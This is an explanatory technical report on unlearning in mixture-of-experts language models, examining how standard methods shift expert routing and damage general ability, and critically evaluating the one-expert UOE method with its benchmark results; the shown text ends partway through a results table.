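# Unlearning in mixture-of-experts language models: routing shifts and the one-expert method (UOE)

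## Mixture-of-experts models and how knowledge is removed from them

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or a piece of one). Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues reported in a November 2024 preprint, *UOE: Unlearning One Expert Is Enough*, that standard unlearning methods change which experts an MoE model uses and badly damage its general ability, and that updating a single well-chosen expert avoids most of the damage. On Qwen1.5-MoE, one of the models they tested, the simplest standard method cut accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 0.60 to 0.34. When restricted to one expert, the same method cut accuracy only to 0.50 and removed about as much of the target knowledge.

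The two lead authors, Haomin Zhuang of the University of Notre Dame and Yihua Zhang of Michigan State University, presented the work with five co-authors at the ACL conference in Vienna in July 2025, under the new title *SEUF: Is Unlearning One Expert Enough for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs?* (2025). In the preprint, Zhuang and colleagues confine unlearning to one expert in the whole model, but in the ACL version they allow M experts, with the original method as the case M = 1. Later papers call the method SEUF, short for Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework. This report calls it UOE throughout because other groups went on to rerun the one-expert form.

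### Inside an MoE layer

According to Herbst, Wermter and Lee in *The Expert Strikes Back*, mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs have become the dominant way to scale language models. Their main attraction is that they can store a great deal while doing little computation per token. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. An MoE layer replaces that network with N feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token.

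Write u for the vector that represents a token when it reaches the layer. The layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies u by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives one raw number for each expert.
2. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$ that add up to 1.
3. The router keeps the K highest scores as weights, $g_i = s_i$, and sets the weight of every other expert to 0. This is top-K routing.
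4. The chosen experts process u, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to it:

$$h = u + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u)$$

If four experts have scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a token, and K = 2, only experts 1 and 2 run for that token. The layer adds 0.4 times the output of expert 1 and 0.3 times the output of expert 2. Some models rescale these two weights so that they add up to 1 again, which makes them 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one of the later studies of UOE, defines the layer this way. Rescaling doesn't change which experts are chosen.

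The router either selects an expert or leaves it out entirely. Suppose a change to the model lowers expert 2's score from 0.3 to 0.24 and raises expert 3's from 0.2 to 0.26. The scores have barely moved, but expert 3 has replaced expert 2. When unlearning causes this kind of change, it is called a selection shift, and it is the core of Zhuang and colleagues' diagnosis.

Sparse routing also affects training, because a token produces a gradient (which determines how each weight changes) only for the experts that processed it. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) express an expert's gradient as the average over its own tokens, scaled by how often the router chose it. Training a model to learn or unlearn a text therefore doesn't update the experts that the text never activates.

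Many MoE models also have shared experts, which process every token without routing. Their output is added as a further term in the formula above. In the DeepSeek design, shared experts are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise instead of each keeping a copy. If some of the unwanted knowledge is stored in a shared expert or in the attention part of the model, editing one routed expert cannot erase it and can at most disturb how the model uses it.

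### The unlearning objective and the base methods

Unlearning starts from a trained model and two bodies of text. The forget set carries the knowledge to remove, and the retain set stands in for everything worth protecting. Most methods then adjust the model's parameters θ to minimise a sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as it gets better on the retain set. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that text would produce such a model, but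 unlearning is meant to avoid the computation this requires, so researchers usually judge the outcome by test scores.

The formula doesn't specify which parameters may change. A standard method can update all of them. UOE restricts which ones can be updated and adds a penalty on the router, so it needs a base method to supply the losses. Zhuang and colleagues combined it with four base methods.

Gradient ascent (GA) is the crudest. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error on a text; GA raises it on the forget set, and has no retain term. Its weakness is that the error has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show in a small classifier that the push on an example stays about as strong after the model has already forgotten it, so the model keeps moving. On a benchmark of invented author biographies they watched general ability drop quickly to zero while the output turned to gibberish.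 (Zhuang and colleagues credit GA to Eldan and Russinovich's 2023 paper on forgetting Harry Potter, which in fact trained a model on substitute answers. Zhang and colleagues trace GA to other work, including that of Jang and colleagues in 2022.)

Gradient difference (GDIFF) combines GA with ordinary training on the retain set, weighted by λ. The retain term counteracts the damage, but the forget term is still unbounded.

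Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on the forget term. It compares the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set text with the probability that the original model gave it. Call the ratio r. The forget loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set, with β > 0 a setting. Differentiating shows what it does: the gradient is that of GA multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start r = 1 and the factor is 1, so NPO begins as GA. As the model forgets, r approaches 0, the factor follows, and the push fades out.

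How soon the factor fades depends on β, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes GA as β goes to 0. Zhuang and colleagues set β to 0.001, which is very low. If r refers to a whole passage, the factor is still 0.95 after the passage's log-probability has fallen by 100, whereas with β = 0.1 it would be practically zero. Zhuang and colleagues also gave NPO a retain loss, so their NPO probably behaves much like GDIFF for a good part of the run.

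Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's predictions and works on its internal activations, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. For forget-set text it drives the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector, scaled up by a large constant. For retain-set text it holds them close to what the original model produces:

$$\| h(x_f) - c\,v \|^2 + \alpha\, \| h(x_r) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_r) \|^2$$

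In this formula, h is the activation, v is the random vector, c is its scale, and α is the weight on retention. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), where it is also called CUT.

Of the four methods, only GDIFF and NPO appear in every later study. Xie and colleagues leave out RMU, and Zhu and colleagues replace plain GA with a variant that applies gradient ascent to the forget set and penalises drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

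### How the studies measure forgetting and damage

Most of the evidence comes from two measures. Forget accuracy is the unlearned model's score on questions about the removed knowledge, and utility is its general ability after unlearning. Neither means much alone, because a model that had lost all its abilities would also score badly on those questions.

The main test of forgetting is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write roughly 4,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, or closely related topics, so that the published set can't serve as a manual. Unlearning uses a separate collection of papers and documents from the same field, and the retain set is usually WikiText, a set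 of Wikipedia articles.

Full forgetting on WMDP means a score of 0.25, the same as random guessing. A score far below that would not be better, since a model would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them. Zhuang and colleagues test only the cybersecurity part, where Qwen1.5-MoE scores 0.42 before unlearning and DeepSeek-V2-Lite scores 0.38. Full forgetting would lower these scores by only 0.17 and 0.13, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods is little evidence that one works better. Xie and colleagues also test the biosecurity part, where the same Qwen model starts at 0.65 and full forgetting would lower its score by 0.40.

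RWKU tests facts about 200 celebrities. Zhuang and colleagues chose 100 of them as targets and used their Wikipedia descriptions as the forget set. The model fills in blanks and answers short questions, and its score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear, in order, in its reply. Full forgetting gives a score of 0, but so does nonsense output. Checking what the model can still do is therefore even more important here than with WMDP.

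MUSE concerns copyrighted text. It comes in a news version, which Zhu and colleagues use, and a version built on the Harry Potter books, which Xie and colleagues use. There are several scores:

- Verbatim memorisation measures how closely the model continues a passage from the forget set word for word. The score counts shared wording, and some of that arises by chance: models that Shi and colleagues, the makers of MUSE, trained without the text still scored roughly 14 to 20 out of 100. Full forgetting would bring the score down to about that level.
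- Knowledge memorisation compares the model's answers about the content with the correct ones. Here too full forgetting means the score of a model that never saw the text, which is above 0 because such a model can still guess some answers.
- Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider could tell from the model's probabilities that the text was in its training data. The ideal is 0, and a large value on either side of it is a failure.
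- Knowledge of the retain set, from a separate set of questions, serves as the measure of utility, so it should stay high.

Zhuang and colleagues avoided MUSE because its protocol first trains the model on the text in question, and this training is unstable in MoE models. Xie and colleagues skipped that step because the larger Qwen model they used had already memorized much of Harry Potter.

Nearly everyone measures utility with MMLU, a broad set of four-option questions on school and university subjects. A successful method leaves this score unchanged. Guessing also gives 0.25 here, so the damage is larger than it first looks. GA lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score from 0.60 to 0.34, removing about three quarters of the model's margin over chance, while UOE removed a little over a quarter.

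MMLU also contains some questions close to the forbidden subjects, so a small drop in the MMLU score can be a side effect of real forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a November paper on dense models that still pairs WMDP with MMLU, examines these neighbouring topics. Zhuang and colleagues ask the MMLU questions with no worked examples in the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues use a few for their main results, so the two sets of utility figures are not directly comparable.

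### The models

Four MoE models account for the results. The expert counts are per layer.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts | Chosen per token (K) | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 2.4 billion | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45 billion | 12.9 billion | 8 | 2 | none |
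| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 128 | 8 | none |

Zhuang and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They chose these models to represent two ways of making an MoE model. The Qwen developers converted a finished dense model, while the DeepSeek developers trained theirs as an MoE from the start. Zhuang and colleagues used Mixtral only to compare methods that update a small share of the parameters, because they lacked the computing power for more. The 2026 studies added Qwen3-30B-A3B.

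The share of a model's parameters in one expert varies widely across this table. UOE updates 0.41% of all parameters in Mixtral, which has eight large experts per layer, but only 0.06% in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 experts, so a single expert cannot be more than about 0.016% of the model. If a given body of knowledge takes up a roughly fixed amount of space, one expert should hold less of it as designers make experts smaller.

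All four models are small compared with the leading models of 2026. Zhuang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and dates from January 2025.

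## What ordinary unlearning does to routing

### The pilot study

Zhuang and colleagues first tested whether existing unlearning methods work on MoE models. They applied GA, GDIFF, NPO and RMU to two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and to two dense models for comparison, LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They used the WMDP task and let all parameters change. For each of the sixteen combinations of method and model, they tuned the settings and plotted the best result, with the drop in forget accuracy on one axis and the drop in MMLU accuracy on the other.

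The dense models did clearly better. Every method substantially lowered the MoE models' utility. Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 0.60 to between 0.30 and 0.46, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 0.55 to between 0.31 and 0.47. NPO did the least damage to both, but it also left the most knowledge in place.

The comparison is rough. The drop in forget accuracy understates unlearning in models that start with a low score. For example, GA reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's forget accuracy to chance, a drop of only 0.13. The dense and MoE models also differ in size, training data and developer. The dense model from which the Qwen developers built Qwen1.5-MoE would have been a tighter control. Each result comes from a single run, but the utility losses are probably too large to be due to random variation.

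Zhuang and colleagues repeated GA, updating only the routers or only the experts, to test whether the choice of parameters was the cause.

| Parameters updated | Qwen1.5-MoE: forget accuracy | Qwen1.5-MoE: utility | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: forget accuracy | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.419 | 0.598 | 0.380 | 0.550 |
| Everything | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.246 | 0.315 |
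| Routers only | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.238 | 0.332 |
| Experts only | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.260 | 0.344 |

Neither restriction helped. Changing only the routers still brought forget accuracy down to chance and removed about 86% of Qwen1.5-MoE's margin over chance on MMLU. Routers are unlikely to store facts about cybersecurity, so low forget accuracy doesn't show that the experts have lost the knowledge. Utility can also collapse while every expert is intact.

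### How concentrated routing is

Zhuang and colleagues next looked at which experts process the forget set. DeepSeek-V2-Lite sends each token to 6 of 64 routed experts, so if the experts were used evenly, each would receive 9.4% of the tokens (6/64). On WMDP text, about six to nine experts in each layer received most of the tokens. This is close to the most concentrated pattern possible, since every token must go to six experts. Zhuang and colleagues regard these experts as holding the unwanted knowledge and call the others non-target experts.

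In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on ordinary text in DeepSeekMoE, which also has 64 routed experts and uses six per token. Very few experts handle over half of the routing decisions within a domain such as English prose, French questions or school mathematics. When they ran the model with just the highest-weighted expert instead of all six, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only about 5%.

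Chaudhari and colleagues also compared the vectors that a layer produces with one expert and with six, and found a cosine similarity as high as 0.95 in some layers (1 would mean the same direction). This result is weaker than it looks, because both vectors include u, the input that the layer adds to its experts' output, and so would be similar even if the experts' contributions were not.

These measurements show where tokens go but not where knowledge is stored, and none of them shows that one expert is sufficient for a topic. Xie and colleagues also found that WMDP text activates several experts in both DeepSeek and Qwen models, and they take this as a reason to update more than one expert.

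### Selection shift

Zhuang and colleagues compared the experts selected for forget-set text during GA with those the original model had selected. The overlap, averaged over all layers, fell steadily as unlearning continued. It fell even when they froze the routers.

This is less strange than it sounds. A router's scores depend on its own weights and on the vector u that reaches it, and freezing fixes only the weights. Once unlearning has altered an expert in one layer, that layer's output changes, and the next router applies its old weights to a new u. If W is the router's matrix and δu is the change in its input, the raw scores change by

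$$\delta s = W\,\delta u$$

Whether this alters the selection depends on how close the scores were. In the earlier example, four experts had scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and K = 2, so the router selected experts 1 and 2. If changes in earlier layers turn these scores into 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.1, the router selects experts 2 and 3 instead. Expert 1, which had the largest weight, no longer runs for this token, although this router and its four experts are unchanged.

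Zhu and colleagues measure the effect with routing stability. For each token and layer, they divide the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning by the number chosen at either time:

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{|S_{\text{before}} \cap S_{\text{after}}|}{|S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{after}}|}$$

In the example, the two pairs share one expert and contain three in total, so routing stability is 1/3. The final figure averages this value over all test inputs and layers. A value of 1 means the model routes exactly as it did originally. That isn't necessarily ideal, since a model that had never seen the forget set might have learned to route differently.

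On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhu and colleagues found a routing stability of 0.21 after GDIFF, 0.42 after GA with a penalty on drift (KL), 0.43 after RMU and 0.45 after NPO. With eight experts per token, a stability of 0.45 means that roughly five are the same as before unlearning, and 0.21 means that fewer than three are. Picking eight of the 128 experts at random would give about 0.03, so GDIFF preserved some of the original routing. On Qwen1.5-MoE, stability after RMU was 0.35.

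Zhu and colleagues also tried RMU with frozen routers on the larger model. Stability rose from 0.43 with trainable routers to 0.57 with frozen ones, which means that about six of the eight experts stayed the same. This moderate gain was not enough to protect utility, which was 0.32 with frozen routers and 0.35 with trainable ones. Freezing the routers means that unlearning can change only the other parameters, which may have damaged the experts more.

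Zhuang and colleagues measured routing on the forget set, where some change might be harmless or even welcome. Zhu and colleagues measured it on the retain set, where the model should work as before, so a shift there could more directly explain the lost utility.

Selection shift also occurs in knowledge editing, which overwrites individual facts in a trained model. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B with four editing methods designed for dense models, then measured the same overlap in layers 11 to 40. The overlap was between 0.16 and 0.54, and was nearly the same for prompts about edited facts as for prompts about untouched ones. The paper's own method, which blocks changes that would alter the inputs to later routers on text worth preserving, kept the overlap between 0.87 and 0.90.

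Gu and colleagues say they confined the edits in this test to layer 7 or earlier, so the routers they measured had shifted without being edited. But the paper's appendix lists other layers for three of the four older methods. The fourth, UnKE, changed only layer 7 in all experiments, and the overlap was still only 0.42 to 0.52. The same four people produced this study and the measurements by Zhu and colleagues, so the two are not independent. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning also changes routing significantly.

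### The shortcut explanation

Zhuang and colleagues explain the loss of utility as a chain of four steps:

1. Unlearning lowers the forget loss partly by sending forget-set tokens away from the experts that hold the knowledge. They call this a shortcut, because the score improves while the knowledge stays where it was.
2. The tokens now go to non-target experts, which never held the knowledge.
3. The forget loss acts on whichever experts process the tokens, so it now changes these experts instead.
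4. Unlearning something from experts that don't contain it damages their other abilities, and utility collapses.

They measured only part of this. In their experiments, the overlap on the forget set and the forget loss fall together, and utility ends up low. But almost any large change to the model could produce these trends. Fine-tuning and knowledge editing also shift the routing, even though they have no forget loss to lower through a shortcut, so the shift alone is not evidence of one.

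There is better evidence that rerouting is available as a shortcut. The runs that trained only the routers brought WMDP accuracy down to chance. Zhu and colleagues also say that the unlearning loss produces larger gradients for the routers than for the experts, which would make rerouting the easier way to lower the loss. This is plausible because one small matrix controls access to every expert in a layer.

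The last two steps are inferences. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test whether the newly chosen experts lacked the knowledge, or measure how much each expert was damaged. For step 4 they cite earlier work on whole models, which found that utility can drop sharply when a model has to unlearn something it doesn't know. An individual expert may or may not behave the same way. Collapse also occurred in their routers-only runs, where no expert changed, so it doesn't require step 4.

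Xie and colleagues offer a competing explanation that doesn't depend on a shift in expert selection. In their account, the retain set may do little to protect the experts that forget-set text uses most, because retain-set text is rarely routed to them.

### Repairing the routers afterwards

One experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes close to a causal test of these explanations. They first ran an unlearning method without constraining routing. They then adjusted only the routers to restore the original scores for retain-set text.

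For one layer, let X be the matrix of router inputs for retain-set text in the original model, and W the original router. After unlearning these have become X̃ and W̃. The aim is a correction Δ such that

$$(\tilde{W} + \Delta)\,\tilde{X} \approx W X$$

This is a least-squares problem with a direct solution, so it needs no further training. The corrected router gives the altered inputs nearly the same scores that the original inputs got. A frozen router can't do this, because it keeps its old weights while its inputs change. The correction restores both the choice of experts and the weights on their outputs, so it tests routing in a broad sense that includes both.

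The results on WMDP with Qwen3-30B-A3B were as follows. The original model's utility was about 0.70.

| Method | Stability, uncorrected | Stability, corrected | Utility, uncorrected | Utility, corrected | Forget accuracy, uncorrected | Forget accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDIFF | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GA with a drift penalty (KL) | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
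| NPO | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Under RMU, the correction recovered almost 90% of the lost utility while forget accuracy stayed near chance. With the other methods, it recovered between 50% and about 70%. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the model from the pilot study, it raised utility after RMU from 0.38 to 0.63. This is strong evidence that disturbed routing is a cause of the utility loss and not just a result of it.

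However, it is hard to reconcile with Zhuang and colleagues' claim that the harm comes mainly from damage to non-target experts. If unlearning had ruined those experts, sending ordinary text back to them should have helped little. After RMU it helped a great deal, so most of them must still have worked. This conclusion is an inference from reading the two papers together and appears in neither.

The inference is weaker for methods based on gradient ascent (GA), and Zhuang and colleagues tracked the shift under GA. On MUSE, GDIFF reduced the score for retained knowledge to 4.3. The correction restored routing stability from 0.26 to 1.00, but the score rose only to 9.4. After RMU, the same correction raised the score from 14.2 to 39.2. GDIFF had evidently done serious damage outside the routers, though these results don't show whether it was in non-target experts, busy experts or the attention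 layers.

The test does not perfectly isolate the effect of the correction, for two reasons. Zhu and colleagues trained each configuration until its forget accuracy roughly matched the baseline, so the corrected and uncorrected figures may not come from exactly the same unlearned model. NPO's forget accuracy was 0.33 without the correction and 0.25 with it, which suggests that the models differed. Also, in any layer where the correction fails a check on the restored scores, their procedure switches to a different method that constrains the router during training. They describe such failures as rare.

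Zhu and colleagues also tested which text's routing matters. Using RMU with the training-time constraint, they preserved the original routing for either the forget set or the retain set. Utility rose from 0.35 to only 0.41 when they preserved routing for the forget set, but to 0.65 when they preserved it for the retain set. The shift that Zhuang and colleagues observed on forget-set text therefore seems to account for little of the lost utility, at least in this model and with this method. Yet UOE's anchor loss is meant to prevent that shift, by keeping the router on the expert that the forget set uses most.

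## The one-expert method and its authors' experiments

### The algorithm

UOE follows directly from the diagnosis by Zhuang and colleagues. If unlearning does its damage by spreading to experts that never held the knowledge, it should do less damage when confined to an expert that does hold it, with the router kept on that expert. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample text from the forget set. Zhuang and colleagues found that a little over 100,000 tokens is enough.
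2. Run the original model on the sample and compute an affinity score for every expert in every layer.
3. Take the expert with the highest score in the whole model as the target expert.
4. Freeze everything except the target expert and the router in its layer.
5. Run any base method on these parameters, with the anchor loss added.

An expert's affinity score is the average weight the router gives it on the sample:

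$$A_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \bar g_i(p), \qquad \bar g_i(p) = \frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p} g_i(p,t)$$

Here n is the number of passages in the sample, $T_p$ is the length of passage p in tokens, and $g_i(p,t)$ is the weight of expert i for token t of that passage, or 0 if the router does not select that expert. The formula averages over the tokens of each passage and then over the passages. The score can rank experts differently than a count of tokens would. Suppose one expert processes 60% of the tokens with an average weight of 0.1, and another processes 30% with an average weight of 0.4. The second has the higher affinity score, 0.12 against 0.06, and contributes more to the layer's output.

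Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the score in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* to decide which experts to train on a new task. They found that 32 samples of 4,096 tokens, about 131,000 tokens in all, were enough to identify the relevant experts. They also compared the six most used experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Two samples shared nearly all six if they came from the same task and almost none if they came from different tasks. This gives some reason to hope that editing one expert will spare other subjects, although their tasks (legal judgments and Cherokee translation, for example) differed from each other much more than cybersecurity does from the rest of computer science.

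For the celebrity texts of RWKU, the highest affinity score in DeepSeek-V2-Lite was the target expert's, at 0.211. The scores of the 64 routed experts in a layer add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.016, far below the target expert's score. Even so, other experts receive about four fifths of the router's total score in that layer.

The anchor loss compares the router's output with a vector that has a 1 for the target expert and a 0 for every other expert:

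$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} (g_i - a_i)^2$$

E is the number of experts in the layer. If the router's output is (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) and expert 1 is the target, the loss is (0.4 − 1)² + 0.3² = 0.45. If unlearning shifts the selection to experts 2 and 3, with weights 0.3 and 0.35, the loss rises to about 1.21. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the base method's forget and retain losses.

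Zhu and colleagues object that this is a soft penalty, which discourages drift but still allows it. The anchor loss also pulls the router towards sending everything through the target expert, rather than holding it where it was. In the example, the loss is already 0.45 before unlearning has changed anything, and it reaches 0 only when the target expert has all the weight.

### Why only one layer

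An alternative is to unlearn the most relevant expert in every layer. When Zhuang and colleagues tried this in their 2024 preprint, utility fell from 0.555 to 0.247, which is no better than guessing. They attribute the drop to selection shift carried over from earlier layers.

With one target layer, this problem disappears, at least in that layer. Everything before the layer stays frozen, so its router receives the same vectors for a given text as in the original model. The router's selection of experts can therefore change only if its own weights change, and freezing them would keep the selection fixed without an anchor loss. Zhuang and colleagues instead train the router and penalise it for moving away from the target expert.

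The anchor loss doesn't cover routers in later layers, so they can still shift. According to the preprint, UOE targets fairly deep layers in both main models. This may help, since an edit near the end of the model can disturb fewer routers.

### Results on the two benchmarks

The method's best results are for Qwen1.5-MoE on WMDP. The original model has a forget accuracy of 0.419 and a utility of 0.598.

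| Base method | Forget accuracy, standard | Forget accuracy, UOE | Utility, standard | Utility, UOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.339 | 0.501 |
| GDIFF | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.530 |
| NPO | 0.345 | 0.320 | 0.461 | 0.547 |
| RMU | 0.261 | 0.254 | 0.356 | 0.535 |

RMU provides the clearest evidence for UOE. Forget accuracy is at chance with and without UOE, but UOE avoids about three quarters of the utility loss while tuning only 0.06% of the parameters. NPO keeps the most utility but forgets the least. Its forget accuracy is 0.320, so the model retains about 40% of its original margin over chance.

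The results on DeepSeek-V2-Lite were more mixed. UOE raised utility after GA from 0.315 to 0.510 and after RMU from 0.454 to 0.542, but both times it also left more of the targeted knowledge in place. With RMU, forget accuracy was 0.253 without UOE and 0.286 with it. The model starts at only 0.380, so over a quarter of its margin over chance survived with UOE. Part of the gain in utility may therefore reflect milder unlearning. With NPO, UOE lowered forget accuracy from 0.320 to 0.290 and left utility almost unchanged, at 0.479 against 0.470.

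On RWKU, UOE combined with GA, GDIFF or NPO lowered DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on the celebrity questions from 0.538 to zero, with utility between 0.525 and 0.549. Without UOE, the same three methods left scores of 0.08 to 0.19 and resulted in lower utility.

The 35% improvement in utility that Zhuang and colleagues report in their abstract is a gain in percentage points, and the largest among sixteen combinations of method, model and benchmark. Standard RMU reduced Qwen1.5-MoE's utility on RWKU to 0.242, slightly below chance, whereas RMU with UOE left it at 0.598, practically the original level. A gain that large is possible only when the baseline's utility has collapsed. The forget score in this case was also somewhat worse with UOE, at 0.072 against 0.020. Utility was higher with UOE in all sixteen combinations, by a median of about 9 points, though by less than 1 point in two of them.

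The abstract also claims an improvement in forgetting of up to 5%. That matches the result for GDIFF with Qwen1.5-MoE on WMDP, where forget accuracy fell from 0.296 to 0.245. The figure understates the RWKU results, in which GDIFF's score on DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 0.190 to zero.

### Other ways to update few parameters

UOE might work simply because it changes so little of the model, regardless of which part. Zhuang and colleagues therefore compared it with two methods designed for efficient fine-tuning, each combined with GA.

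Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two narrow matrices. It adjusts the whole model but trains few parameters. Expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT), the method for which Wang and colleagues devised the affinity score, trains whole experts. In every layer, it selects experts from the top of the ranking down until their scores add up to a threshold, which Zhuang and colleagues set to 0.15. It freezes everything else, including the routers. ESFT works well for its original purpose. Across six kinds of task, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 50.2 for ESFT, 51.0 for training all parameters and 44.9 for LoRA.

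These are the results on WMDP:

| GA combined with | Qwen1.5-MoE: parameters tuned | Qwen1.5-MoE: forget accuracy | Qwen1.5-MoE: utility | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: parameters tuned | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: forget accuracy | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UOE | 0.06% | 0.299 | 0.501 | 0.06% | 0.270 | 0.510 |
| LoRA | 0.87% | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.92% | 0.266 | 0.230 |
| ESFT | 3.13% | 0.315 | 0.451 | 2.86% | 0.274 | 0.511 |

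LoRA destroyed both models, so updating few parameters is not enough by itself. Qwen1.5-MoE had a utility of 0.2689 after LoRA unlearning on WMDP and the same utility after unlearning on RWKU. DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 0.2657 on WMDP and 0.2295 on MMLU, and Xie and colleagues later got the same two scores from GDIFF on a Qwen model. Matches to four decimals probably mean that these models had collapsed into answering every question with the same letter. LoRA is therefore a weak baseline here, and a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint might have done less damage.

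ESFT comes closer to UOE than LoRA does. On WMDP, it ties with UOE in both forgetting and utility on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and nearly ties on Mixtral, but UOE leads on Qwen1.5-MoE. On RWKU, UOE leads by 0.571 to 0.443 on Qwen1.5-MoE and by 0.549 to 0.500 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The claim that UOE significantly outperforms such methods is therefore fair for LoRA but too strong for ESFT. In a later rerun by Xie and colleagues, ESFT kept more utility than UOE.

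UOE doesn't always tune the fewest parameters. On Mixtral, LoRA tunes only 0.26%, against 0.41% for UOE and 14% for ESFT.

### One, three or six experts

Zhuang and colleagues tested how the number of experts affects utility in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using GA on WMDP and comparing results at a forget accuracy of about 0.25. They chose the extra experts either from the target expert's layer or from different layers.

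| Experts updated | Utility, same layer | Utility, different layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 0.285 |
| 6 | 0.465 | 0.257 |
| 1 plus the shared experts | 0.355 | not tested |

One expert does best. Within a layer, though, going from one expert to six costs only 4.5 points, while going from one to three across layers costs over 22. The poor result for shared experts is easy to believe, because every token passes through them. (Zhuang and colleagues say this test included four shared experts, which is the number in Qwen1.5-MoE. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two per layer, so either the label is wrong or the experts came from more than one layer.)

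To explain the pattern, they write the total update as a weighted sum of the selected experts' gradients:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i \in e_M} \lambda_i \nabla \mathcal{L}_i$$

They argue that these gradients may partly cancel within one layer and therefore cause moderate harm, but that gradients in different layers affect different levels of processing and destabilise the whole model.

This argument is shaky. Each expert has its own weights, so the gradients of two experts can't cancel. Their effects on the layer's output could cancel, because the experts' contributions are added together there. But all the experts are trained to lower the same loss, and there is no obvious reason why their effects should oppose each other.

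The paper's own data also contradict the cancellation argument. On Qwen1.5-MoE with RWKU, a single expert was still best, but spreading several experts over different layers preserved more utility than keeping them in one layer. This reverses the order of those two options, which the argument doesn't predict.

The ESFT result is a further problem. ESFT updated 2.86% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which is roughly 50 experts, or about two in every layer. With the same base method, model and benchmark, utility was 0.511 after ESFT but 0.285 after UOE on three experts in different layers. Editing experts in many layers therefore cannot be ruinous in itself. One difference is that ESFT freezes all routers, while UOE trains the router in each layer it edits and steers it towards the chosen experts. Retraining the routers may cause most of the harm when UOE covers several layers. The pilot study supports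 this explanation, since training only the routers was enough to wreck both models. Running UOE on the same experts with frozen routers would help to test it, though ESFT's training settings may also have contributed to the difference.

### Which expert, and does the anchor matter?

If UOE works by removing knowledge from the expert that holds it, a randomly chosen expert should do much worse. Zhuang and colleagues ran this comparison with RMU:

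| Model and benchmark | Forget score, original | Forget score, target expert | Forget score, random expert | Utility, target expert | Utility, random expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | 0.419 | 0.254 | 0.351 | 0.535 | 0.595 |
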